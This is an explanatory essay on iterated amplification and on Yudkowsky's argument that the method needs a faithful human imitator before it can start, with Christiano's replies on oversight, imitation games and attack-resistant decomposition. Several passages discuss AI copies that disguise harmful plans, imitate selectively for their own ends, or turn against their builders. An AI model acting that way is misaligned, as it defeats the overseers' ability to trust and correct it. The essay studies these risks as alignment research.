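# The imitation paradox in iterated amplification: does the method need a copy of the human before it can start?

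## How iterated amplification works and why it needs cheap answers

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, the person combines the answers, and the system then trains on the result. Each round improves the copies, so the person can take on harder questions in the next. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, reported the first experiments. Other authors call the method iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

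A machine-learning model needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing, in order to improve. A program can compute this measure for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labeling photographs. It is harder to get one for designing a city's transit system, because nobody can reliably produce the best design or tell which of two designs is better, and the results take years to come in. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses the example of securing a large computer network. Nobody can check every detail of such a defense, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. A person can also judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Iterated amplification assumes that people can split a task and handle its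 smallest pieces, and it tries to use these two abilities to build a training signal for the whole task.

Iterated amplification still appears in current work on scalable oversight, the attempt to extend human judgment to AI systems stronger than their overseers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it beside debate and several other mechanisms, and warns that some tasks do not split cleanly and that a subtask can lose the context it needs. Training also takes far more answers than people can give, so something else has to answer in their place.

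### The person, the agent and the amplified system

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the agent in training X. The amplified system, written Amplify^H(X), is H working with several copies of X.

In the 2018 version, the amplified system works by delegation. H reads a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. H reads that answer and writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of turns H answers the original question. To compare two transit designs, H might ask which one passengers would find more useful, what each would cost, and what could go wrong with each. H then has to weigh usefulness against cost and risk, and no outside fact determines how. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines replies, and X has to learn that standard along with the skill.

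This process is slow because each answer takes several calls to X and some of H's time. Distillation removes the delay by training X to give in one step the answer that the amplified system reached in many. The improved X then replaces the old one inside the amplified system, which makes the system stronger, and training continues.

The process can start with an untrained X. At first X answers at random, so its replies are useless and the amplified system can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The copies don't need to cooperate efficiently, because X still has something to learn from if ten of them together do even 10% better than one alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

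Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this version imitative amplification because X is trained to reproduce the amplified system's answers (a different version trains X on ratings). With unlimited data and a perfect learner, he writes, X would match an enormous tree of humans who consult one another. The whole case for the method's safety depends on the tree being made of humans, but in practice very few of its nodes can be.

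### The four processes

Christiano and colleagues added a second model, the human predictor H', to save H's time. H' learns to make the decisions that H makes inside the amplified system. Their training procedure runs four processes in parallel.

1. Record H at work. Draw a question Q, let H answer it with X's help, and store the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). The subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ and the final answer A are H's decisions. The subanswers A₁ to Aₖ come from X.
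2. Train H' on those transcripts to predict H's part of them, that is, each subquestion and the final answer.
3. Draw more questions and answer them with Amplify^H'(X), the same system with H' in H's seat. Keep only the question and the final answer.
4. Train X on these pairs by supervised learning, the ordinary kind of training in which a model sees a question and learns to predict the answer that goes with it.

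H produces none of the pairs that X trains on. H's judgment affects X only through H', because the transcripts shape H' and the outputs of H' shape X. The 2018 experiments used this division of labor, but a hand-written program stood in for the human.

The pairs also leave out the subquestions, so X never has to reproduce the decomposition and may reach the same answer by a quite different route. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

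Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting transcripts of H and updating H' throughout training, because H' predicts how H responds to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing. If H' were trained only on H's responses to the gibberish of an early X, it would have no examples of what H does with a competent reply.

### The score that board games supply

This procedure most closely resembles expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves. A slow tree search, the expert, uses those proposals to choose which lines of play to examine, and in their experiments it typically ran 10,000 simulated games per move. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert picks a move in each, and the apprentice trains to imitate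 those moves. This also improves the expert, because its search is then guided by a better apprentice.

The apprentice corresponds closely to X, the tree search to the amplified system, and the imitation step to distillation. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano drew the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned in much the same way, and called the program a proof of concept for his proposal.

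The games have something that the proposal lacks, and the training objective of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, shows exactly where it enters. AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives a set of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it to minimize

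l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with z, the actual result of the game under the rules (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The middle term is imitation, since it pulls the network's move probabilities toward π, the move probabilities produced by the tree search. The last term only keeps the network's parameters θ from growing large. Because the search uses v to judge positions, game results correct the search as well as the network.

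In iterated amplification, the model X trains only on a counterpart of the middle term, and nothing corresponds to z, the result of the game. A game of Go has a winner even if both sides move at random, but a comparison of two transit designs has no final position that rules can score. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. OpenAI described the same difference more hopefully, saying that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal while amplification builds one from scratch.

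In Hex, a search that misjudges positions loses games, and the losses show up in training. But in iterated amplification, if H' habitually combines subanswers in a way that H never would, X learns to do the same, and there is no score to reveal the error. Only fresh transcripts of H can correct it.

The expert in these games is also fast. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, searching for about 40 milliseconds per move, with 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generating the games. Anthony and colleagues had far less hardware, and their program spent most of its running time producing expert moves. They also wanted a network that predicts the winner, but training one without severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent samples, and playing that many games with the expert's tree search was well beyond their computing budget. So they used games played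 by the apprentice, a faster imitation of the expert, and accepted a prediction of how the apprentice would fare instead of the expert.

That is the same substitution as using H' in place of H, and they made it even though their expert was only a slow program. A human expert is several orders of magnitude slower, and nobody can copy one onto more machines. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) accordingly describes IDA as similar to AlphaZero, but with a learned model of human reasoning steps in place of the fixed game simulator.

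### The price of one question

One of the five toy tasks in the 2018 paper makes the cost easy to count. Take a permutation σ of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to some item in the list, with no two going to the same place. The question is where item x ends up after 63 applications of the rule, written σ⁶³(x). Looking up a single application, σ(x), is a primitive question, which means that whoever asks it gets the correct answer at once and for free. For anything longer, H halves the problem:

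- for an even number of applications, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x));
- for an odd number, do the same and then apply σ once more.

Suppose a person, H, is asked to find σ⁶³(x). H asks for σ³¹(x) and receives y, then asks for σ³¹(y) and receives z. Finally, H looks up σ(z) and reports the result. This is one decision episode, in which one person handles one question from start to finish.

If other people answer the two questions about σ³¹, each of them needs two answers about σ¹⁵. Each of those answers needs two about σ⁷, and each of those needs two about σ³, which take only three lookups each. Counting from the top, a single question takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 episodes. The people in this tree make 63 lookups between them, as many as one person would make by applying the rule 63 times in a row, so the halving alone saves no lookups. Christiano and colleagues say that the decompositions for all five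 tasks are inefficient when run directly as a recursive procedure.

Once X has learned to answer questions about σ³¹ in one step, H needs only one episode, with two calls to X and one lookup, instead of 31.

Ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples on these tasks, so ten million questions is a reasonable round number for a training set. If the questions are like this one, they take 310 million episodes when people fill the whole tree and ten million when X answers the halves. At an assumed minute per episode, that is nearly 2,600 working years of 2,000 hours each without X, and about 83 with it.

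Both figures depend on assumptions. Sixty-three episodes per question is the number for the hardest case. Christiano and colleagues mixed easy and hard exponents, so the full tree averages 11.4 episodes per question, for a total of 114 million. The ten million stays the same, because every question, easy or hard, takes one episode at the top of the tree. They also trained X on each pair about ten times before discarding the pair. If the ten million counts those repeats, only about a million distinct questions need answers, and the 83 years shrink to about eight.

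A large organization could supply eight working years of labor, or even 83, since a hundred people could do 83 years of work in ten months. But the result would be a model that can follow a permutation of 64 items. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more samples, and a person comparing two transit designs will need longer than a minute. The hundred people also couldn't answer the questions in advance, because the answers have to come from H working with the current X. An answer that H gave with the help of last month's X would reflect what X could do then.

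Depth makes the full tree impractical much sooner than the number of questions does. A question that takes d levels of halving needs 2ᵈ − 1 episodes, which is more than a million at twenty levels. Evans and colleagues note that the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they consider it a key property of the method that training never has to build the whole tree. But they caution that nothing guarantees a model can compress an exponential tree into one call. A small network, for example, cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step, however good its teacher is. Where X fails to learn the halves, H has to go down a level and run the extra episodes.

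### Two seats to fill

Sampling means drawing an answer from a model or a person, and it is cheap when drawing millions of answers is practical. Iterated amplification needs cheap sampling in two places, and cheap sampling saves something different in each.

The first is the lower part of the tree, where X answers the subquestions instead of H. In the permutation example, X reduces 31 episodes to one, and it saves more on deeper questions. By design, X starts with simple questions and must answer well at each level before H relies on it for the next. H also reads X's answers before using them, and can ignore an absurd one or ask something else.

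The second place is at the top level, where a person splits each new training question and combines the replies. A person has to do this for every question however good X becomes, which is where the 83 years come from. If H' does this work instead, people only have to handle enough questions to train H', not every question that X trains on. In the 2018 experiments, that meant tens of thousands of questions or fewer, while plain supervised learning used tens of millions.

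Some designs don't use a separate predictor. Hubinger notes that X itself can take H's place for a fixed share of the questions, or more often when X is confident, and he considers the result effectively the same. Evans and colleagues train one model both to split tasks and to solve them. These choices affect the engineering, but in each design a model still makes decisions that a person would otherwise make.

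Errors by H' are riskier than errors by X lower down in the tree, because no person reads the final answer H' gives in the third process before it becomes training data. H' will also meet questions that H never handled, and subanswers from an X that has changed since the last transcript. If H' answers differently from how H would in those cases, X learns from those answers and no longer approximates the intended tree of consulting humans.

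So H' is useful only if it answers as H would. Training X therefore seems to require that we already have such a model, even though that is a large part of what the training was meant to produce.

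## The case that the method needs what it is meant to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that he could see no way out of this circle. Capability amplification means making a system more able by having several copies of it work together. The piece is a barely edited summary of Yudkowsky's doubts, with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the proposal, so the replies matter as much as the objections.

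His argument about imitation comes down to five premises.

1. A system that imitates a person exactly is as safe as that person, because its answers have the properties of the person's answers and no others.
2. Imitating a person exactly is harder than outdoing them, because the imitator needs all of the person's abilities on top of its own.
3. So the weakest AI that could do it is already very powerful, and probably smarter than any human.
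4. Iterated amplification cannot have produced that AI, because the method cannot start without it. Someone would have to build it in some other way, with no assurance that it is safe.
5. A weaker AI could manage a rougher copy, but the safety in premise 1 came from exactness and may disappear quickly without it.

He concludes that people can't use the method to build a powerful aligned AI (one that tries to do what its operators want) unless they already have an aligned superintelligence.

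### What an exact copy would rule out

The first premise answers a difficulty that Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. (His X is any property that a trainer can test for, not the agent X.) Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program, check that it solves cubes and count the moves. But the program might also modulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and no test of cube solving would reveal this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to produce whatever scores well, and the score covers only the property that somebody thought to test.

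An exact imitation of a programmer would write the signaling program only as often as the programmer would, and most programmers would never write it. So nobody has to think of the hidden extras in advance. This is why Yudkowsky says he remains excited about Christiano's thinking despite his objections.

Christiano agreed that a perfect imitation would get around the problem, but said that he finds perfect imitation implausible and that his approach does not depend on it. He would use two other tools. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter system judges a weaker agent's actions with some access to the reasoning behind them. The smarter system would be the amplified system, since H with several copies of the current agent should be able to tell when the next agent is deceptive. The second is a set of techniques for finding situations in which an agent would behave badly, or for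 showing that there are none. Christiano called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu writes that imitation serves mainly to get a new agent started. He says most of the assurance that the agent is aligned comes from a kind of reinforcement learning in which the amplified system rewards the agent, questions it about its reasoning and punishes subversive answers. He calls it a common misconception that the agenda consists only of running an assistant for longer and imitating the result.

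This reply gives up premise 1 and relies on oversight instead. That works for Christiano's wider agenda but is less helpful for imitative amplification, whose safety case depends on the tree of humans. If the copies in the tree are inexact, something else has to compensate for their errors.

### Shuusaku and the pocket calculator

For the second premise, Yudkowsky compares a Go program that has to beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, with one that has to play so much like him that a scholar of his games couldn't tell the difference. He thinks the second program is harder to build, because it has to find the moves Shuusaku would have made, even when they reflect his habits or mistakes, while the first can win with any moves. A commenter named Eli explains in notes under the post that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone, but few, and perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable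 from them.

His other example is a pocket calculator. A person is far smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that takes the calculator's skill at arithmetic on top of the person's own abilities. An AI that imitates a person has the same problem. So an AI that could pass as human in a strict Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from people by its answers, would probably have to be smarter than everyone else taking part.

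Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had made a more cautious version of this claim two years earlier, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They asked whether imitation could extend to work such as an engineer designing a new type of jet engine or a topologist answering mathematical questions. They thought it plausible that the system would need a detailed psychological model of the person, and that learning one might be much harder than learning to do the engineering directly. They left this as a question for research. By 2018 Yudkowsky was calling the general point obvious, though he offered no new measurements.

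Christiano replied that he totally agreed, and gave this as a reason not to rely on perfect imitation, so the two of them don't disagree about premise 2. But the difficulty of copying a person exactly isn't enough to establish how powerful the copier must be. A second pocket calculator imitates the first one perfectly without any extra ability. The calculator example shows how hard imitation is for a system built differently from its target. A neural network learning from H's transcripts is such a system, so the premise does apply to H'. But part of the difficulty is missing information, which more intelligence doesn't supply. No student of Shuusaku's games, however clever, can recover a habit that the surviving records never show.

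A good copy is also different from a perfect one. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) applied the same idea to GPTs, language models trained to predict the next word of human text, and argued that their training task is harder than being a human. Christiano agreed that such a model would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but said GPT-4 was nowhere near that limit, so the difficulty of a perfect score revealed little about GPT-4 itself. The same applies to H', which will never predict H perfectly.

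### The AI that would have to come first

To get from the second premise to the third, Yudkowsky argues that an exact imitator would have to be able to learn, from data, systems equivalent to an entire human brain. He cannot see how such a learner would fall short of superintelligence. It would also have to learn to imitate whole amplified systems, since distillation requires X to do so.

If Yudkowsky is right, iterated amplification has two problems. First, people could build dangerous AI some time before anyone could build an exact imitator, so a careful project would have to wait while others went ahead. Second, the imitator would be an unaligned superintelligence, and its builders would need it before the first round of training. They might have a separate way to direct it safely at the task of imitation, but then iterated amplification would depend on an earlier alignment method that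 already works on very powerful AI. Yudkowsky asks why they wouldn't use that method directly.

One commenter under the 2018 post objected to the word "superintelligence". Systems that learn from data can become faster, more accurate or able to learn more complex things, but the commenter saw no reason why this should suddenly give them goals of their own. An extremely good model of a human brain might be no more inclined to escape than a program that predicts stock prices. Yudkowsky thinks a learner of that strength could give harmful answers without its users noticing. The fourth premise therefore requires both a powerful imitator and a real chance that it would use its power against its builders.

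Yudkowsky also considers an easier target, imitating people with an IQ of only 90. In the version of the proposal he had heard, each person being imitated works for at most a day. The copies would still have to remain generally intelligent and well-meaning when assembled into a huge, strange bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole. He thinks imitating people this well would still take a very powerful AI.

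Christiano answered that the copies don't have to be that good. He wants imitations that "mess up all over the place" but never do what he calls problematic optimization, which means searching for ways to bring about something nobody wanted. Such copies might be too incompetent to be useful, and he said amplification would have to deal with this. His aim is a setup in which an agent can be much dumber than a human without being any less aligned.

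### Three ways it could end

Yudkowsky ends up with three possible outcomes:

- The method never starts, because its builders wait for the computing power and the human samples that good imitation demands.
- It fails, because they start with AIs too weak to imitate people.
- It kills them, because they start with a superintelligence.

The method can work only if the imitators are weak enough to be harmless but strong enough to achieve something when many of them work together. Yudkowsky does not prove that this is impossible. He worries that builders would have to lower the quality of the imitation a lot before it became much easier to achieve, and that the resulting imitators would not be very intelligent, not be human, or not be known to be aligned.

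Rohin Shah summarized the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, and a commenter reproduced the summary under the post. The two problems that worried Shah most were inexact imitation and whether many limited agents could reach high levels of ability together. Using simpler agents eases the first problem because they are easier to copy, but it worsens the second because more of the ability has to come from combining them.

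Yudkowsky also said what would change his mind. He uses D for the amount of imperfection that the method allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified system built from such copies. He would start to take a practical interest if he believed all of the following:

1. AIs able to learn both kinds of copy will arrive before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
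2. Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, in spite of the imperfection.
3. The copies are capable enough together to perform a "pivotal act", roughly an action big enough to change humanity's prospects decisively, and the alignment of the parts carries over to the whole.
4. There is a way to get faithful copies. Either the builders can trust a single powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or they can combine many untrusted ones and use real human answers to expose the unfaithful, without needing too many of those answers or too much computing power.

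He would accept a computational slowdown of about 20 to 1, but not a million to 1. Christiano was stricter and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would leave the method "almost totally doomed". But a need for a million people would not have deterred him.

None of these conditions requires exact imitation. D can be greater than zero as long as the copies stay good, combine into something capable and can be checked. So Yudkowsky treats exactness as one way to get a trustworthy copy, and doubts that anyone has found another. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but could not see why they should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, which was how he understood Yudkowsky's estimate.

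### Three meanings of "matches the human"

The argument looks tighter than it is because a copy can match H in three different senses:

- **Equal ability:** the copy does H's tasks as well as H does them.
- **Equal distribution of answers:** on every question it may meet, the copy gives each possible answer with the same probability as H. This is exact imitation.
- **Equal trustworthiness:** the copy is no more likely than H to work against the people who rely on it.

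If a copy's answers have the same distribution as H's on every question, the copy has H's ability, and its answers can do no more harm than H's would. The reverse does not hold, since a program that beats Shuusaku at Go may play nothing like him.

A model that learns only from human answers can become more capable than the people it learned from. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs, but also like an astrologer on astrology. Its answers approximate the pooled answers of many people rather than those of any one person, so it is both more knowledgeable than a particular H and different from that H.

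A model can also predict H well on each question and still have the wrong distribution. In 2015, Christiano suggested that an AI that works well under human direction could work nearly as well with predictions of the human's instructions. Yudkowsky (2015) agreed only if the predictions were "really actually accurate", and gave an example. Suppose a person makes some vital remark in one round out of every hundred. A model that always gives the most likely response will never make the remark, though its absence won't look like a mistake in any single round. Over a million rounds, the model will have left out about 10,000 of these remarks.

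Sampling responses with the person's own probabilities would restore the remark at about the right rate, but that may not be enough either. The person might speak up in the hundredth round because nobody had done so in the previous 99, and a model that is given each round separately could not predict this. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to call this a plain prediction error, and replied that it was the sort of error a system with partial coverage would make.

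A copy's trustworthiness can also vary separately from its ability and its distribution of answers. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points dumber but otherwise identical, even though it would match neither Christiano's ability nor his distribution of answers. If he knew only that the copy's outputs were numerically close to Christiano's, he would expect to lose the guarantee very fast, because a clever adversary can fit a lot of harm into a small change. If he knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, he would have no protection against harm that people can't detect. In the last two cases, the copy may look far more like Christiano than the dumber version does.

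A thought experiment in the comments also suggests that an assistant can be trustworthy without being a good imitation of anyone. In it, humans have to help aliens with something important, accept their corrections and avoid catastrophes. The humans would get many details of alien life wrong and could never pass for aliens. The commenter recalled Christiano saying that a reasonable training procedure could probably still make them safe and useful. The commenter doubted this at first but came to find it more plausible, because there seem to be few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognize.

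Another commenter distinguished ordinary errors from harmful plans disguised as harmless ones. If Christiano doesn't disguise harmful plans, a very accurate copy of him would do so only if it contained a gross error, though small undetected errors would be normal. This argument is fair for a copy whose errors come from imperfect learning, but much weaker for a system that imitates Christiano for reasons of its own. Such a system could be accurate almost always and choose its exceptions, so accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't distinguish it from the first kind of copy.

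### Where the argument fails for a partial copy

Premise 1 requires the copy's answers to have the same distribution as the human's. Equal ability would not be enough, nor would a good match on only the questions tested. Premise 2 compares exact imitation with superior ability, and is plausible when the target is everything a person can do. Premises 3 and 4 then assume that iterated amplification must begin with such a copy.

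That assumption fails when H' only has to copy a narrow part of what a person does. A short program, like the one that stood in for H in the 2018 experiments, can match H's distribution exactly on the permutation task by applying the halving rule, and it has no general intelligence. So the difficulty of imitating a whole person doesn't show that H' has to be powerful.

A partial copy of H may be too limited to be useful. A program that halves exponents cannot decide how much passenger comfort is worth in a comparison of two transit designs. The less of H a model copies, the less reason there is to think that many copies working together could make that judgment. A partial copy avoids Yudkowsky's third outcome, in which a superintelligence kills its builders, but it may lead to the second.

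The argument is weakest as a proof at premise 5, which concerns trustworthiness. An inexact copy isn't necessarily dangerous, as the example of the dumber Christiano shows, but it may not be safe either. Yudkowsky has shown that a builder who gives up exactness needs some other reason to trust the copy, and Christiano offers oversight by the amplified system.

That oversight also needs a starting point, because in the first round the amplified system is hardly better than H alone. The first agent therefore has to be weak enough for H to check. Zhu suggests a question-answering system that its builders restrict, for example by limiting how long it can reflect before it answers. This is much easier to start from than a copy of a human. But the check has to cover H' as well as X, and the four-process procedure from 2018 includes no such check.

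## The case for copying only a small part of human work

Comparing two transit designs requires knowledge of costs, passengers and construction. In iterated amplification, X supplies that knowledge, so H' doesn't need most of it. H' only has to write the next subquestion and, at the end, combine the replies into an answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore expected H' to need much less training data than a model that learns the whole task.

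In the permutation task, H' has little to learn because the halving steps are the same for every permutation. H' receives only the running list of questions and answers, never the whole permutation, while X has to work out where an item lands in a new permutation. H' also has a built-in mechanism for copying symbols from earlier steps, which helps because each answer goes directly into the next question.

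### Five tasks and a program in H's place

The 2018 experiments covered five tasks of this kind, and Christiano and colleagues counted how often the training procedure called the program that stood in for H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of a permutation? | Ask twice about half as many applications | 7,000 |
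| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
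| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |

Each task began with instances of size 8, and the size rose towards 64 whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning, with the same gradual increase in difficulty. X learned all five tasks, and at worst needed modestly more training steps than the supervised model. The researchers counted this as a success because the supervised model was trained on correct answers, and amplification is for tasks where nobody can supply them.

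The ordinary learner used tens of millions of answers, more than 400 times the 24,000 calls to H in the most demanding task. If each call were a one-minute episode with a person, the 7,000 calls for the permutation task would take about three working weeks, compared with the 83 years estimated earlier for working without H'.

Saving human time requires some extra computation. The system runs both H' and X between three and ten times to produce one training answer. This takes roughly as long as training X on the answer, so the computation per question about doubles. The researchers produced the answers in parallel on a second machine, which kept the total running time the same.

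The shortest-path task gives the best support for copying only a small part of the work. H has no method for finding a route, so H asks X for the first point on the way from x to y. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbor of x. If both candidates are next to x, H asks X for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. X's early guesses are noise, but they improve because H keeps choosing the better of two. So a model that copies H has to learn how to compare candidates, while X learns to find good ones.

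But a program that always follows the same rule is far easier to copy than a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would split them. They chose tasks with computable answers so that they could grade X. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask had a reasonable chance of being a training question itself. For a real task, the designer would have to build such a set without knowing what H will ask.

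They also remarked that modeling H on a realistic task might require a high-quality language model. This brings back part of the circularity. A model that can predict which subquestion a transit planner will ask next already partly imitates people, even if it learned from ordinary text and not from H, and somebody has to build it before amplification can start.

They still thought that the saving would carry over to real tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without help. Splitting can't be harder, since anyone who could answer alone could ignore X. But H' has to split questions as H would, and Yudkowsky's comparison with Shuusaku applies to that. The permutation task has one obvious split, but a person comparing transit designs might begin with the price, the risk of delays or the people who would lose their bus stop, so a model could split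 the question sensibly but differently from H. That may be good enough for getting useful answers, but it is less reassuring for a safety case that depends on a tree of humans, especially at the last step, where H weighs one benefit against another.

### Making the human easier to copy

The comparison with Shuusaku assumes that he plays as he always did. If he were alive and wanted the program to succeed, he could give up the moves it never finds and win in a plainer style. Christiano proposed something similar in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He was concerned that practical AI systems will be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user before it can imitate a person.

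The proposal is a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system, a discriminator that learns to tell a human's answers from an imitator's. Suppose the task is to write an explanatory document of a certain quality.

1. Hugh and Arthur each write a document.
2. Eva reads both and guesses who wrote which.
3. Training rewards Eva for correct guesses, and rewards Arthur when Eva takes its document for Hugh's. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is.
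4. Hugh finds out what gave him away and tries to write more like Arthur. He still has to produce a good enough document every time.
5. They play again, until one of them can make no further progress.

Suppose Eva recognizes Hugh by his jokes, which Arthur can't reproduce. Hugh stops making jokes, because the document doesn't need them. Eva then recognizes Arthur by its factual errors. Hugh can't start making the same errors without failing at the task, so Arthur has to stop making them. In this way Hugh and Arthur drop whatever differences the task doesn't require.

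The game's structure comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce examples that a second model can't tell from real ones. In those networks the real examples are fixed, but in Christiano's game the person who produces them cooperates with the imitator. This weakens Yudkowsky's second premise, that imitating a person exactly is harder than outdoing them. The premise is plausible when the person's behaviour is fixed, but Hugh can adapt his behaviour to what Arthur is able to do.

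Hugh can't always adapt his behavior enough for Arthur to match it. The game can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, the tasks both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but Eva will always know which of them did it. Their intersection therefore includes no way of moving, and further rounds of the game won't change that.

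More formally, the intersection fails at a task if Eva can learn to sort all the ways of doing it into a "Hugh" group and an "Arthur" group, and neither Hugh nor Arthur can learn any of the ways in the other's group. Christiano argues that when training fails, this must be the reason. If Arthur is failing at the task, Eva can tell him from Hugh, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva can tell success from failure. Since neither Hugh nor Arthur can do anything more to stop her from telling them apart, each must be unable to learn anything in the other's group.

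This argument assumes that Eva can recognize success, which is hard when no outside test exists. Eva might learn from Hugh's examples to spot a badly written document, but if a comparison of two transit designs contains a flaw that Eva can't see, Arthur has no reason to remove it. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for. The Arbital essay suggests that he could learn this by trial and error, or the builders could make Eva's model transparent or train Eva to explain its judgments. He may also need AI assistants.

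Christiano hoped that the game would be safer than training Arthur to achieve results. Arthur's reward depends only on whether Eva mistakes its output for Hugh's, so nothing in the game directly rewards an effect on the world. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it can treat the action as a sign of Arthur, and the game then discourages Arthur from taking it.

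Playing the game for every decision would take a lot of human work, so Christiano proposed letting most of Arthur's actions through unchecked. Occasionally, either at random or because another system flags a possible error, the process pauses before an action takes effect. Hugh, who hasn't seen Arthur's choice, produces his own action with Eva's help, and Eva guesses which action came from whom. Arthur learns to choose every action as if it were about to be checked. The amount of human work then depends on how often checks occur.

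In iterated amplification, H would play Hugh's part, and the task would be to split a question and combine the replies. H could, for example, start every comparison from the same checklist, because H' can reproduce a checklist. But H also needs a way of weighing cost against comfort that H' can reproduce, and there may not be one that H would accept. The abilities that H and H' share may also be much weaker than those of either one. Christiano said amplification would still have to build up from those shared abilities to everything Arthur can do, and he was less certain how often this would work than he was for his simpler proposals.

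### A person who answers only a billion questions

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed restricting H much more severely to protect the people in the tree from attack. He uses "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Ten copies of the same person offer no protection, because an argument that convinces one will convince all ten. His remedy is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that nobody reads anything as complex as the original question.

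This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a process that thinks up questions at random, for instance by recalling an event from a person's life or by typing random characters. He writes μ(Q) for the probability that the process produces the question Q, and defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so that common questions count as simple ones. Half of the time, the process picks a random question and outputs one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If every question leads to N subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ that can come from the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on satisfies

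μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The subquestion Q′ is therefore simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′. With 16 subquestions to a question, the limit is 1/32, so the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its source. "When did this happen?" does so easily, since it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one.

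He also estimated how simple the pieces would have to be. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds can write about 200,000 in a working year. He thought ten people looking for weak points, instead of choosing questions at random, could easily test whether 100 million random questions include an attack. He felt safe relying on 100 million questions and unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know where in between the attacks would begin. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", a version of H who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

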